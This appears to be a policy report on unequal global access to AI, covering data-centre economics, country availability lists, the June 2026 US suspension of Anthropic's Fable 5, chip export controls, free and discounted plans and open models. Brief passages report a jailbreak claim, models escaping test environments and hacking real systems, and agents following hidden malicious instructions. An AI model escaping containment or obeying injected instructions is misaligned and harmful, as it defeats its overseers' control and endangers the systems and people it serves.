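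A large data centre that pays its bills can make it easier to finance a new power plant, which may also serve nearby towns. But if the government supplies the data centre from an overstretched grid, everyone else will have more power cuts. Where the grid is unreliable, the data centre also has to pay for batteries or diesel generators.

Data centres often need water for cooling. Brookings reports that they are among the fastest-growing industrial users of water in India, and that some in Brazil compete with farms for it. Many cooling methods that save water use more electricity.

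An idle chip costs almost as much as a busy one. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and lasts five years. Before electricity and staff, that comes to 68 cents per hour of use if the chip runs around the clock, and $2.74 if it runs a quarter of the time. A large cloud company can keep its chips busy by selling time to customers in many countries and time zones. A national centre with a few hundred users will find that harder. Newer chips also do more work for the same money, so a machine that sits idle for its first two years loses much of its value.

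### Shared chips in India and South Africa

India has one of the largest public computing programmes outside the rich countries and China. Under the IndiaAI Mission, the government pays for access to a pool of chips, sets the terms of use and subsidises use by Indian start-ups, researchers and universities. Brookings puts the pool at about 18,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the usual type of AI chip, which was its approximate size after the first round of bids in early 2025. Later that year, the government said the pool had grown to about 38,000. In 2024 the cabinet approved about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) for the whole mission, which also covers training, start-ups and other work.

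Private companies supply the machines and the government pays part of the users' bill, so it does not have to own them. This avoids some of the risk of idle chips, because the government pays as the chips are used instead of paying for a building in advance. The supply of chips is still small for a country of more than 1.4 billion, at about one for every 38,000 people.

South Africa's publicly owned Centre for High Performance Computing gives researchers across southern Africa time on its machines. Sharing makes sense for countries whose universities could not keep a centre busy on their own. But the centre serves scientists, and would not give the region's hospitals or software companies a dependable way to run AI models.

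Richer countries have instead committed large sums to AI. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund has set aside more than $40 billion for models, data centres and chips. By comparison, Uganda's national income is about $50 billion a year.

### Should poorer countries build or adopt?

David Grigorian argues in the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) that many poorer governments can spend little on building up a domestic AI industry because they already have high public debts. They also often measure the full cost of such support poorly. He thinks they can still benefit by governing better and making it easier for businesses to put existing AI to productive use.

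Much of a government's support for a data centre never appears in the budget as spending. The government may offer cheap land, a tax holiday, a low electricity price or a loan guarantee. If it guarantees a $500 million loan and there is a 20% chance that it will have to pay the whole amount, the expected cost is $100 million, although the budget may show nothing that year.

The World Bank also favours adoption, and recommends "small AI", meaning cheap tools for particular tasks that people adapt to local needs. Mahler and colleagues give the example of an app that runs on a phone and identifies crop diseases from a photograph. It needs little data and works where the signal is poor. Such tools work without a data centre but still need a decent phone, so the rise in memory prices also limits their use. They also do much less than a frontier model, which can answer questions that the app's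 makers never thought of.

Others want poorer countries to own more AI infrastructure. *From Divide to Delivery*, a paper from the American foreign policy think tank CSIS, compares this infrastructure to the ports and roads of a century ago and recommends that the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund make it a central part of what they finance. It argues that outside help is needed because the necessary upgrades often cost more than governments can raise quickly. Cheap loans would reduce interest costs, but they would not create demand for an underused data centre. The comparison with roads is also imperfect, because a road remains useful for much longer than a chip.

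In *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, Proenca (2026) considers a future in which AI and robots do much of the world's valuable work. In that future, "whoever owns the robots gets rich", and poor countries can no longer grow by exporting goods made with cheap labour. Proenca therefore wants firms in poor countries to acquire as much productive, AI-enhanced capital as they can.

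If that future arrives, a country that only rents AI could miss most of the gains. This is a serious objection to relying on adoption alone. But Proenca's advice concerns machines that help firms produce things, of which data centres are only one kind. A Ugandan factory that buys robots and rents the AI to control them might gain more than the government would from a half-empty data centre. Grigorian also wants businesses to put AI to productive use, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

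Most poorer countries have a weak case for building large AI data centres with public money. They can buy inference from abroad, producing it at home is rarely much cheaper, and idle chips lose value quickly. A small amount of local capacity is easier to justify for sensitive records, research and emergencies. A government can start by renting chips for its hospitals and universities, as India does for researchers through subsidies, and consider building only once those users would keep a data centre busy.

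Spending public money on electricity and connections is less risky. A power line also runs lights, pumps and refrigerators, so it would be worth having even if AI proved disappointing. Lowering charges for text messages might require hardly any public money, only a regulator willing to challenge the operators.

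## Who decides which countries may use the strongest models?

Even people with a good internet connection and enough money need permission to use a frontier model. The developer decides which countries to serve and which organisations get a new model first, but its government can overrule it. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that is the US government, which has restricted exports of AI chips for years and briefly restricted two models in June 2026.

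### Country lists

Each of the three companies publishes a list of the countries it serves. OpenAI says it does not support its API in any country missing from its list. The table compares the three lists with the 193 members of the United Nations.

| | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini API |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN members missing from the list | 19 | 8 | 9 |
| Low-income countries among them | 10 | 2 | 3 |

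The figures for Claude come from the April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?*, adjusted for two countries where Anthropic has since made Claude available. The other figures come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* and Google's list for software developers, both from June.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all leave Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria off their lists of supported countries. OpenAI also leaves out Venezuela, and Google leaves out Afghanistan and Myanmar. Anthropic leaves out all of these, as well as the Central African Republic, Eritrea, Libya, Mali, Nicaragua, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Yemen. Claude is unavailable in about 40% of the roughly 25 countries that the World Bank classes as low-income.

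Anthropic may have added some of these countries since April. Eleven of the 19 were still missing in November, according to *美国公司禁止俄中等国公司使用Claude* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

The main reasons Anthropic gives for restricting sales by region concern China. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) mentions general "legal, regulatory, and security risks", then argues that authoritarian governments can force companies to share data or help intelligence services. Such companies could also use Claude's answers to train competing models, a technique called distillation.

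These reasons fit China much better than the Central African Republic, which has almost no AI industry. American law probably does not fully explain the exclusions either, because OpenAI offers ChatGPT in 11 of the countries that Anthropic leaves out, which together have more than 250 million people. Anthropic may be more cautious about sanctions and armed conflict, or it may think small markets are not worth the legal work.

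A country can gain access to a model without anyone explaining why it was excluded before. Ethiopians gained access to Claude by May 2026, according to Addis Insight's *Claude AI Expands Access to Ethiopia* (2026). The Democratic Republic of the Congo followed in September. Mbaya (2026), in *The Quiet Competence of Being “Late” to the AI Party*, reports that the Congolese digital ministry announced the change after approaching Anthropic, but neither side said what had been asked or offered. A government that knows whom to contact may therefore be able to secure access, though one success is weak evidence of that.

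People in excluded countries often use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection seem to come from somewhere else. Mbaya says this was the usual way to reach Claude from the Congo before September. But a business can hardly rely on a VPN, since the model's developer may close the business's account at any time. In *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, OpenAI warns that it may suspend people who use its services from an unsupported country and that it blocks people who pay with a method from one. Under that rule, a Cuban who moved to Mexico could use ChatGPT but could not pay with a Cuban card.

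Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused to serve businesses that are more than 50% owned by companies from unsupported countries, wherever those businesses operate. A mobile operator in Zambia with a Chinese majority owner would fall under this rule, even though Zambia is a supported country. A policy that took effect on 12 November 2026 again makes both location and ownership conditions of use, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). Anthropic may ask for identity documents after someone connects from an unsupported country. Some users said they lost their accounts after showing a Chinese passport, while others said they kept theirs.

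### Who gets a model first

Developers sometimes offer a new model to selected organisations before the public, or instead of the public. In early 2026, Anthropic gave a small group access to Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. It later released Fable for general use, with the same abilities but more safeguards.

The aim is to give defenders a head start. If a bank finds a flaw in its systems before criminals have an equally good tool, it can repair the flaw in time. The developer also learns how people might misuse the model while there are few users to monitor.

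Most of the organisations known to have had early access are in rich countries. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (Rieger, 2026) reports that Canada's government gained access to Mythos in June 2026. Britain's AISI tested Fable's safeguards before release, but that is different from using the model to protect its own systems. Anthropic has extended Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for Mythos, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Its summary of the expansion does not name those countries, so some may be poorer, but no low- or middle-income government is publicly known to be an early user.

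### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The next day, someone claimed on the social network X to have jailbroken Fable, meaning they had got round its safeguards, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and one other model for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers that evening and kept its other models available.

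Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it. It had seen a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor flaws that were already known, and said other companies' public models could find them too. Anthropic argued that no developer could release a new frontier model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a fair and open process set out in law.

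Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in calling the problem minor, and the government may have known more than it disclosed. Outsiders therefore had little basis for judging whether the order was proportionate.

Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions, but foreign customers still could not use either model. Many of the American recipients were among the country's largest businesses, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

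The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access worldwide the next day. As its relationship with the government calmed, and perhaps in return, Anthropic promised to let federal agencies test its frontier models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a return to how things were before, with closer government involvement.

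The interruption lasted about 18 days and probably did limited damage, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and few businesses could have come to rely on it. A similar order against a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would do much more harm.

### Why Anthropic could not block only foreigners

A chatbot company usually knows a customer's email address, payment details and approximate location, but none of these proves citizenship. An Indian engineer in Texas may have an American bank card and internet address, while an American in Nairobi may have neither.

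The U.S. export control order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026). Even a quick passport check would have taken days to build, and millions of customers would have needed longer to complete it.

Business customers made the task harder. If a hospital in Ohio builds Claude into its records system, Anthropic sees requests from the hospital's software and cannot tell which came from a doctor with a Canadian passport. Stanciuc adds that customers share the same cloud service, so shutting it off for all of them was the simplest way to comply.

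Foreigners inside the United States mattered because, under American export law, giving them controlled technology can count as an export to their home country, even if the technology never leaves the United States. This is called a "deemed export". An American firm could therefore break the rules by letting a foreign employee use a restricted model.

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. It advises companies to find out which of their tools send requests to such models, including automatic requests, and which foreign employees can use them.

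If developers learn to check nationality, a future order could be worse for people abroad. In June, American customers lost access too, which gave them a reason to press for its return. With passport checks, a developer could cut off only foreigners and keep most of its revenue. Anthropic's identity checks are a step in that direction, though it introduced them to enforce its own rules.

### Releases since June

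OpenAI soon faced similar pressure. On 26 June it delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. It first offered the model to a small group of vetted partners and gave their details to the authorities. OpenAI later sold GPT-5.6 models more widely.

Anthropic still reserves its least restricted models for approved users. On 30 November it opened Mythos 5.2 to security teams in the U.S. public sector (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). The service runs in a part of Amazon's cloud built for U.S. government work, so a health ministry in Malawi could not use it.

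The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers, the programs that detect and block misuse, were not yet good enough for more capable models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one such model while it improved monitoring.

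This pause affects American and Kenyan students equally, since neither can use a model that Anthropic has not released. It could still widen the gap between countries if approved organisations, most of them in rich countries, get new models while it lasts. Existing models such as Fable 5.2 remain on sale.

### Export controls on chips

Controls on models determine what people can use today, while controls on chips affect what a country can build later. The American chip rules mainly target China but also cover other countries, partly to stop companies there from passing chips on.

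In October 2023 the United States extended its licence requirement for exports of advanced AI chips to more than 40 additional countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Vietnam and richer buyers such as Saudi Arabia. The list did not include India, Brazil or Kenya. Exporters must apply to the Commerce Department, which can refuse or set conditions. Sales to companies headquartered in China need a licence wherever the chips are delivered.

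President Biden's administration proposed much broader export controls in January 2025. Its rule would have capped the number of advanced chips that most countries, including India, Brazil and Kenya, could buy, and would have controlled exports of the parameters of the most powerful closed models. President Trump's administration dropped the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. That left the 2023 licence system as the basis for sales outside China, although the US government has often revised the details.

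For most poor countries, these rules matter less than the price of the chips. A university in Ghana that cannot afford a large cluster gains nothing from permission to buy one. The rules matter more to middle-income countries such as Vietnam, which have the money and engineers for AI data centres but may have to wait for a licence. Frequent rule changes are also a problem, because an investor who needs three years to build a data centre cannot be sure which rules will apply when it is ready for chips.

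### Does restriction make the world safer?

The case for restriction is that the strongest models could be dangerous in the hands of criminals or a hostile army. Johnson reports that in the summer of 2026, models from several companies escaped their test environments and in some cases hacked real systems. A model that can do this by accident could do more damage if someone used it to cause harm. The Trump administration has been especially worried about military intelligence services in China and Russia.

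Restricting access to a new model can also give software makers time to fix flaws before attackers can use the model to find them. Suppose a model can find 100 serious flaws in widely used software. If its developer gives it to software makers three months before releasing it to the public, they might repair 80 of the flaws. Attackers who then get the model would find only the other 20. People in countries without early access also benefit, because a repair to a common phone or operating system usually reaches users everywhere.

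The benefit does not extend to software that only one country uses. An American company with early access has no reason to examine Uganda's tax system or a Bangladeshi bank's payment software. If local engineers cannot use the model, flaws in these systems will remain until somebody else finds them. Repairs can also make users who are slow to install them less safe, because attackers can study a repair to learn what was wrong and then attack machines that don't have it. Clinics and small offices with old equipment are often slow to install repairs.

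Engineers in these countries can still use Fable where Anthropic offers it, but its safeguards block some security work. Anthropic acknowledges that many users find the safeguards too broad. Weaker models from other companies can also find some flaws, so the disadvantage is greatest for difficult flaws in local software, the kind a capable attacker would look for.

Country lists and nationality rules tend to exclude honest users more reliably than determined attackers. A hostile intelligence service can use stolen accounts, recruit a citizen of an approved country or set up a company there, while an ordinary clinic will probably give up when it finds the service unavailable. The rules still help, because the extra obstacles take attackers time and money to get around and make large-scale use easier to detect.

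Early access for vetted organisations is easier to justify than a broad ban by nationality. It depends on what an organisation does and how well it protects the model, and the head start can end after a few months. A Kenyan hospital's security team could pass the same checks as an American one if developers let it apply. Excluding a whole country from an ordinary chatbot is harder to defend on security grounds, especially when another American company already offers a comparable one there.

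### Depending on one government

The June order also worried countries that had good relations with both Anthropic and Washington. Canada had just received early access to Mythos, yet the order made no exception for allies. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called it a "massive wake-up call", according to Rieger. Cohere sells competing models and would gain if customers left American suppliers, but Canadian commentators without a product to sell raised similar concerns.

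Buying from several American developers helps if one company fails or raises its prices, but all of them must obey the same government. In the last days of June, a foreign customer with contracts at both Anthropic and OpenAI could have found that neither would supply its newest model.

Disputes within the United States can also affect customers elsewhere. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove mentions a continuing risk that the government could switch off Anthropic's models at any time. A company in Lagos or Dhaka that builds its product on Claude shares that risk but has little influence over the US government.

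Losing access to these models would do more harm as companies in poorer countries build more on them. Anthropic says Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, has agreed to give Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries and to build products on it for clients. An order that covered all of Anthropic's models would interrupt that work everywhere at once. Open-weight models run on local machines could keep some of it going.

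A country without frontier developers could also ask for firmer promises, such as a contract guaranteeing several months' notice before a service ends. But a developer cannot promise to disobey its own government, so an American company would need the US government's agreement to give such a guarantee. Rich allies can offer the US more in return than a poor country such as Malawi can.

Amodei wants new legislation that would let a federal body decide when developers must pause training. Foreign customers could plan around a law with clear tests and published reasons more easily than around a letter that arrives without warning. American officials would still make the decision, and they would have no duty to consider users abroad, such as a clinic in Malawi, unless the law required it.

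## Can free plans, local prices and open models close the gap?

People who can't afford a frontier model can use a free plan, a cheaper local subscription or an open-weight model. All three make AI far more affordable, but they rarely give people access to the newest flagship models.

### What the free plans include

On 7 October 2026 OpenAI moved ChatGPT to its GPT-6 models. Paying users got GPT-6 Sol and free users got GPT-6 Luna, according to *OpenAI免费开放GPT-6* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Luna's tokens cost one-eightieth as much as those of OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra. In one independent ranking, Luna came behind two other inexpensive models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5.

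In August, OpenAI began letting free ChatGPT users send as many text messages as they like, unless it suspects abuse, and added a button that makes the model reason for longer (OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026)). This is a real change for people used to rationing their questions, although each message still uses mobile data.

Other features remain limited. Engadget's *ChatGPT*, a guide to the free plan, lists caps on voice conversations, uploaded files and images, image generation, long research reports and coding agents. These caps can affect people who depend on voice because they cannot read well, or a nurse who wants to send several photographs of a rash. Free users also get a smaller context window, which fills up faster in a language with a high token premium.

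The other large services also keep their best models for people who pay more:

- **Gemini.** Since 13 November, even Google's $5 AI Plus plan has not included Gemini's Pro models, as Bhatia (2026) reports in *Google's $5 AI plan is getting a major downgrade starting November 13*. The free plan presumably doesn't include them either.
- **Claude.** Anthropic's free plan limits how much people can use it. In February 2026 the company promised to keep Claude free of advertising.
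- **Meta AI.** Meta builds its assistant into WhatsApp at no charge. In most countries, it has used people's conversations with the assistant to choose their ads since December 2025.
- **DeepSeek.** The Chinese company offers its chatbot free and earns money from software developers who use its API.

### Can advertising pay for free AI?

Suppose someone has 20 exchanges a day with a chatbot, each with 500 tokens in and 500 tokens out. At API prices, a month of this would cost 18 cents with Luna and $14.40 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Real conversations use more tokens because the app resends earlier messages each time, but the ratio between the two costs would be the same.

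Ads could plausibly cover the smaller sum, 18 cents a month, almost anywhere. In the last quarter of 2023, Meta earned about $68 per Facebook user in the United States and Canada but only about $5.50 in Asia and the Pacific, or $1.80 a month. To cover the 18 cents, a chatbot would need to earn a tenth as much per user as Facebook did in Asia and the Pacific. To cover the $14.40, it would need to earn eight times as much.

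Donner suggests that ads work best for users who have enough money to interest advertisers but not enough to pay for a subscription. The poorest users fall below that range. Ad revenue may still cover the cost of serving them a small model, but it is unlikely to cover a frontier one.

OpenAI announced in August that it would show ads in India to adults on its free and Go plans, as Prokerala's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* reports. The labeled ads appear below the answers. OpenAI does not show them to users it believes are under 18 or place them near conversations about personal health. Schoolchildren and many people with medical questions therefore bring in no advertising money, so other customers have to cover their costs.

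Free users can turn ads off if they accept tighter limits. OpenAI also uses conversations on free accounts to train its models unless the user opts out, which a nurse typing in a patient's symptoms may not know.

### Local prices and free offers in India

OpenAI first tried its cheapest subscription, ChatGPT Go, in India in August 2025. The plan costs 399 rupees (about $4.40) a month there and $8 a month in the United States.

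In India, Go costs $4.40, or 2.1% of average income, just above the 2% affordability threshold, while a $20 plan costs 9.6%. The discount helps a lot, but the average American spends only 0.1% of income on Go at full price. OpenAI has also discounted Go in other Asian countries, including Indonesia, where it started at 75,000 rupiah (about $4.50), or 1.1% of average income. In Uganda, even the Indian price would be 5.3% of average income.

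In August, Go subscribers and free users had the same default model and unlimited text. TechRepublic's *What Is Free on ChatGPT in 2026?* noted that neither group could use the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary conversations. Go subscribers mainly paid for higher limits on images, files and other tools, and the plan still carried ads.

For a while, many Indians could get a paid AI plan for free. OpenAI offered a free year of ChatGPT Go from 4 November 2025. Jio, India's largest mobile operator, gave customers on certain phone plans 18 months of Google AI Pro, which normally cost 1,950 rupees a month, almost five times the price of a 399-rupee Jio phone plan. Jio's rival Airtel gave customers a year of Perplexity Pro, a paid plan for an AI search engine.

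These offers are now ending:

- The first free years of ChatGPT Go ran out in November 2026. The plan then renews at 399 rupees a month unless the user cancels, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026).
- Jio has stopped giving Google AI Pro to new users, as Chouhan (2026) reports in *Jio Discontinues Free Google AI Pro Subscription for New Users*. It now offers the design program Canva instead, according to Mathrubhumi's *ജിയോ റീചാർജിൽ വൻ മാറ്റം* (2026).
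- Jio customers who signed up in November 2025 should keep their plan until about May 2027. After that, paying the normal price would take about 10% of an average Indian income.

Kanchwala reports in *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* that some users who try to cancel Go can keep it for three months at 99 rupees a month. The offer may appear after they say in a survey that the price is too high and that they would switch to Gemini. This suggests that OpenAI would rather accept a quarter of the normal price than lose these users to Google. It is too early to know how many people will keep paying the full price.

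AI companies have good reason to court Indian users. The Indian newspaper Punjabi Jagran (2026) reports that Indians account for 20% of the world's AI app downloads, and that foreign companies earn 10 billion rupees from AI in India, where 100 million people use it. That is only about 100 rupees, or a little over a dollar, per user. The newspaper also reports that in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing packages for India at $2 to $5.

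Smaller countries could not count on similar offers. An American company that gives away a year of service in India may win tens of millions of customers, but in Malawi it would win far fewer, and most of them could not afford the plan afterwards.

### Why charge less in some countries?

Charging different customers different prices for the same thing is called price discrimination. It can be good for both the seller and poorer buyers.

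Suppose a million people in rich countries would pay $20 a month for an AI plan, and three million people in poorer countries would pay $5. Each subscriber costs the company $2 a month to serve. With a single price of $20, only the richer group subscribes and the company makes a monthly profit of $18 million. With a single price of $5, everyone subscribes but the profit is only $12 million, so the company will choose $20. If it can charge each group a different price, it makes $18 million from the first and $9 million from the second, and everyone gets the plan.

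Charging less in poorer countries works only if the company has spare computing power. Suppose it is short of chips, and a business in California would pay $6 for the computing that a subscriber uses. Selling that computing for $5 in India earns the company $1 less than it could have made, even though the computing costs only $2 to provide. A shortage of computing power therefore hurts customers in poorer countries even if developers don't single them out.

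The other problem is that some people in rich countries will pretend to be in India, if they can, to pay $5 instead of $20. In the example, separate prices stop being worthwhile when more than 600,000 of the million richer customers do this, because each one costs the company $15 in lost revenue and the poorer group brings in only $9 million. A company can usually keep the number much lower by asking for a local payment method.

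API access is much harder to protect from resale. A subscription normally serves one person, but somebody with a cheap API account could resell tokens to thousands of businesses abroad. This may be one reason local discounts are common for chatbots, while API customers in Kampala and California pay the same price in dollars.

Both problems are smallest for cheap plans with small models, because those models use little compute and people in rich countries gain little by buying these plans through India. AI companies have the least incentive to discount frontier agents, which use the most compute and which businesses everywhere want.

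### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers often measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones by counting the months since the best closed model was only as good as today's best open one. This delay is one kind of frontier lag.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average, based on an index that combines scores from many tests. In early 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The first average is shorter partly because it includes open-weight models from outside China, such as Meta's Llama. The second may now be a better guide to how far open models lag, because Chinese developers make many of the strongest ones.

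These estimates may make the gap look too small for people in poorer countries. Both compare published models, but some developers use stronger ones internally before releasing them. The estimates also rely mostly on tests in English. In 2024, the best open model tested on IrokoBench, a set of tests in African languages, achieved only 63% of GPT-4o's score. Newer open models are better, but a model that is a few months behind in English may be much further behind in Wolof.

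The largest open models also need more hardware than most people have. Epoch AI found in 2025 that a model small enough to run on a top gaming graphics card could match frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The card cost up to $2,500, about a year of average income in India, and that price doesn't include the rest of the computer.

### Who uses DeepSeek and Qwen?

Microsoft's report on AI adoption in 2025 estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. The report attributed this to DeepSeek's free chatbot and to partnerships with companies such as Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. DeepSeek's estimated market share was highest in China, at 89%, followed by Belarus at 56%, Cuba at 49% and Russia at 43%. American developers do not officially serve any of these four countries.

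Most DeepSeek users use the company's app, which sends their questions to servers in China, rather than downloading a model. They get a good chatbot free, but they depend on a foreign company just as ChatGPT users do. The open licence matters more to businesses and governments, which can run DeepSeek's models on their own machines or pay a local company to do so.

Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, has spread more among people who build AI products. AI Singapore, a national research programme, makes a model called SEA-LION for Southeast Asian languages. AI Singapore based earlier versions on American models such as Llama, but in November 2025 it released one based on Qwen, which it had trained further on text from the region. One version runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory.

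Open models also carry security risks. In September 2025 a US government testing centre reported that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those using American frontier models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. The American government has an interest in making Chinese models look bad, but any organisation that lets an agent read its email should test for this weakness.

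Developers can also stop publishing their best models. Alibaba did not publish the parameters of Qwen3-Max, its largest model in 2025, though it did publish those of smaller models. If new open releases stopped, users of open models would fall further behind as closed models improved.

### When is it cheaper to run your own model?

An API customer pays for each token, while somebody who rents a chip pays for each hour, whether or not anyone asks a question. The cost of running a model this way is:

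Cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the chip ÷ millions of tokens served per hour

Suppose a chip rents for $3 an hour and runs a medium-sized open model that generates 1,000 tokens a second, or 3.6 million an hour, when serving many users at once. The table counts only output tokens.

| Share of capacity used | Tokens per hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.6 million | $0.83 |
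| 25% | 900,000 | $3.33 |
| 5% | 180,000 | $16.67 |
| 1% | 36,000 | $83.33 |

Running a model on a rented chip that is kept busy is far cheaper than using a flagship API, which costs $40 per million output tokens. If the chip is nearly idle, it costs twice as much per token as the flagship and runs a weaker model. Even at full capacity, it costs more than GPT-6 Luna, which is priced at $0.50 per million.

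A clinic that asks 50 questions a day would pay $72 a day for the chip, or $1.44 per question. Through an API, a question and answer of 500 tokens each would cost 2.4 cents with Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.03 cents with Luna. An API is the better choice for the clinic unless it has to keep its data on its own machines.

A national health line that gets 100,000 questions a day could write all its 500-token answers with one chip if the questions arrived evenly, but it would probably need two for the busy hours. Two chips would cost $144 a day, or 0.14 cents per question, which is one-seventeenth of Fable's price but almost five times Luna's. A single chip would cost less than Fable above 3,000 questions a day.

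The comparison leaves out the engineers who keep the system working. One engineer who costs $1,000 a month would add about 50% to the bill for a single chip. The comparison also leaves out differences in quality. The strongest open models are too large for one chip, and eight chips at $3 an hour each would cost about $17,500 a month.

Renting makes more sense for large jobs that can wait. A university that wants to translate a million pages could rent a chip, run it at full capacity for a few days and then end the rental.

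Many organisations can avoid the problem of idle chips by paying a hosting company for access to an open model through its API. Each host can keep its chips busy by combining requests from thousands of customers. Several hosts can offer the same model, so they have to compete on price. A hospital that uses a host gives up some privacy but can move to another if the first raises its prices. For most small users, this competition is probably worth more than the ability to run the model themselves.

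### Small models for local languages

Some developers make models for languages that the big companies serve badly. InkubaLM, which the South African company Lelapa AI released in 2024, covers Swahili, Yoruba, Hausa, isiZulu and isiXhosa. Its 0.4 billion parameters take up only 0.8 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it can run offline on an ordinary laptop or even some phones.

InkubaLM's developers found that it outperformed many larger models at judging whether a text was positive or negative. A company could use a model like this to sort thousands of Swahili customer complaints at almost no cost. On translation and general knowledge, the developers reported results comparable to those of larger open models, but this is a weak comparison because the larger models had learned little of these languages. A model this small cannot store much medical or legal knowledge, so it would be an unreliable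 tool for explaining a child's fever.

Another approach is to start with a larger open model and train it on local text. In September 2025 Nigeria's government presented N-ATLaS, which the Nigerian company Awarri built on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. It handles Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian-accented English. A model adapted this way starts with much more general knowledge than a tiny model trained from scratch, and costs far less to train than a new large one. But it normally keeps the original tokenizer, so the token premium for these languages remains.

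Developers can also combine local models with a frontier model. The Kenyan telephone service for farmers already uses separate models for speech, translation and writing the answer. A local developer who improves the Swahili speech model makes the whole service better without competing with OpenAI or Google on general knowledge.

Local-language models need steady funding because languages, phones and competing products change. A model that was the best choice for Yoruba in 2024 may be worse than a free chatbot two years later. The recordings and texts its makers collected will probably stay useful longer, because developers can train newer models on them.

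### When does a lag of some months matter?

For many tasks, a model only has to be good enough. If a frontier model first explains fractions well in January, a student whose free model is nine months behind has to wait until October, but after that she can learn fractions as well as anyone else.

Answers to factual questions may already be close to this point. In OpenAI's own evaluation on financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were 62% less common with the free GPT-5.6 Luna than with the older GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with the paid GPT-5.6 Sol. If 20 of every 100 answers from the older model contained an error, that would fall to about 8 with Luna and 6 with Sol.

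A clinic would still want the better model for a dangerous illness, and the gap between models could be larger in the patient's own language. But for routine advice, a nurse would probably gain more from a reliable connection and a supply of medicine than from the newest model.

In a competition, having access only to older models is always a disadvantage, because each new frontier model renews the lead of those who can use it. Claude Fable 5.2 completes about twice as many freelance projects to a professional standard as Claude Opus 5.5, and its lead over a free model could be even larger.

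Open models most clearly fail to close the gap in cyber defence, where early access to a closed model gives vetted organisations a head start on attackers. A bank that has only open-weight models has no such head start, even if its model is only three months old, because attackers get each new ability on the same day. They can also remove an open model's safeguards.

In research, the effect of using an older model depends on who else is working on the problem. A laboratory in Nairobi that competes with one in Boston to find a new antibiotic may lose if its model is six months behind. If the laboratory studies a cassava disease that few people elsewhere care about, an older model delays the result, but someone else is unlikely to publish it first.

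Measuring the gap in months can also hide how large it is. If models improve twice as fast, a six-month lag covers twice as much progress. Open models could then stay six months behind while their users lost more and more work to people with the newest models.

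## Do poorer countries gain when they use AI?

Access to a model does not guarantee that people benefit from using it. The best evidence comes from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the AI and researchers compare the two groups. In trials in poorer countries, AI has helped students, but it has had mixed effects on small businesses and no clear effect on patients' health.

### Advice for small businesses

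*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya. Some of them could ask an AI business adviser, which ran on GPT-4, for help over WhatsApp. The researchers followed the businesses for five months.

Average revenues and profits did not change significantly, according to the journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. Owners whose businesses were already doing well may have done more than 15% better with the AI adviser, while owners of weaker businesses did nearly 10% worse. If half the owners gain 15% and half lose 10%, the average gain is only 2.5%, which a trial of this size could easily miss.

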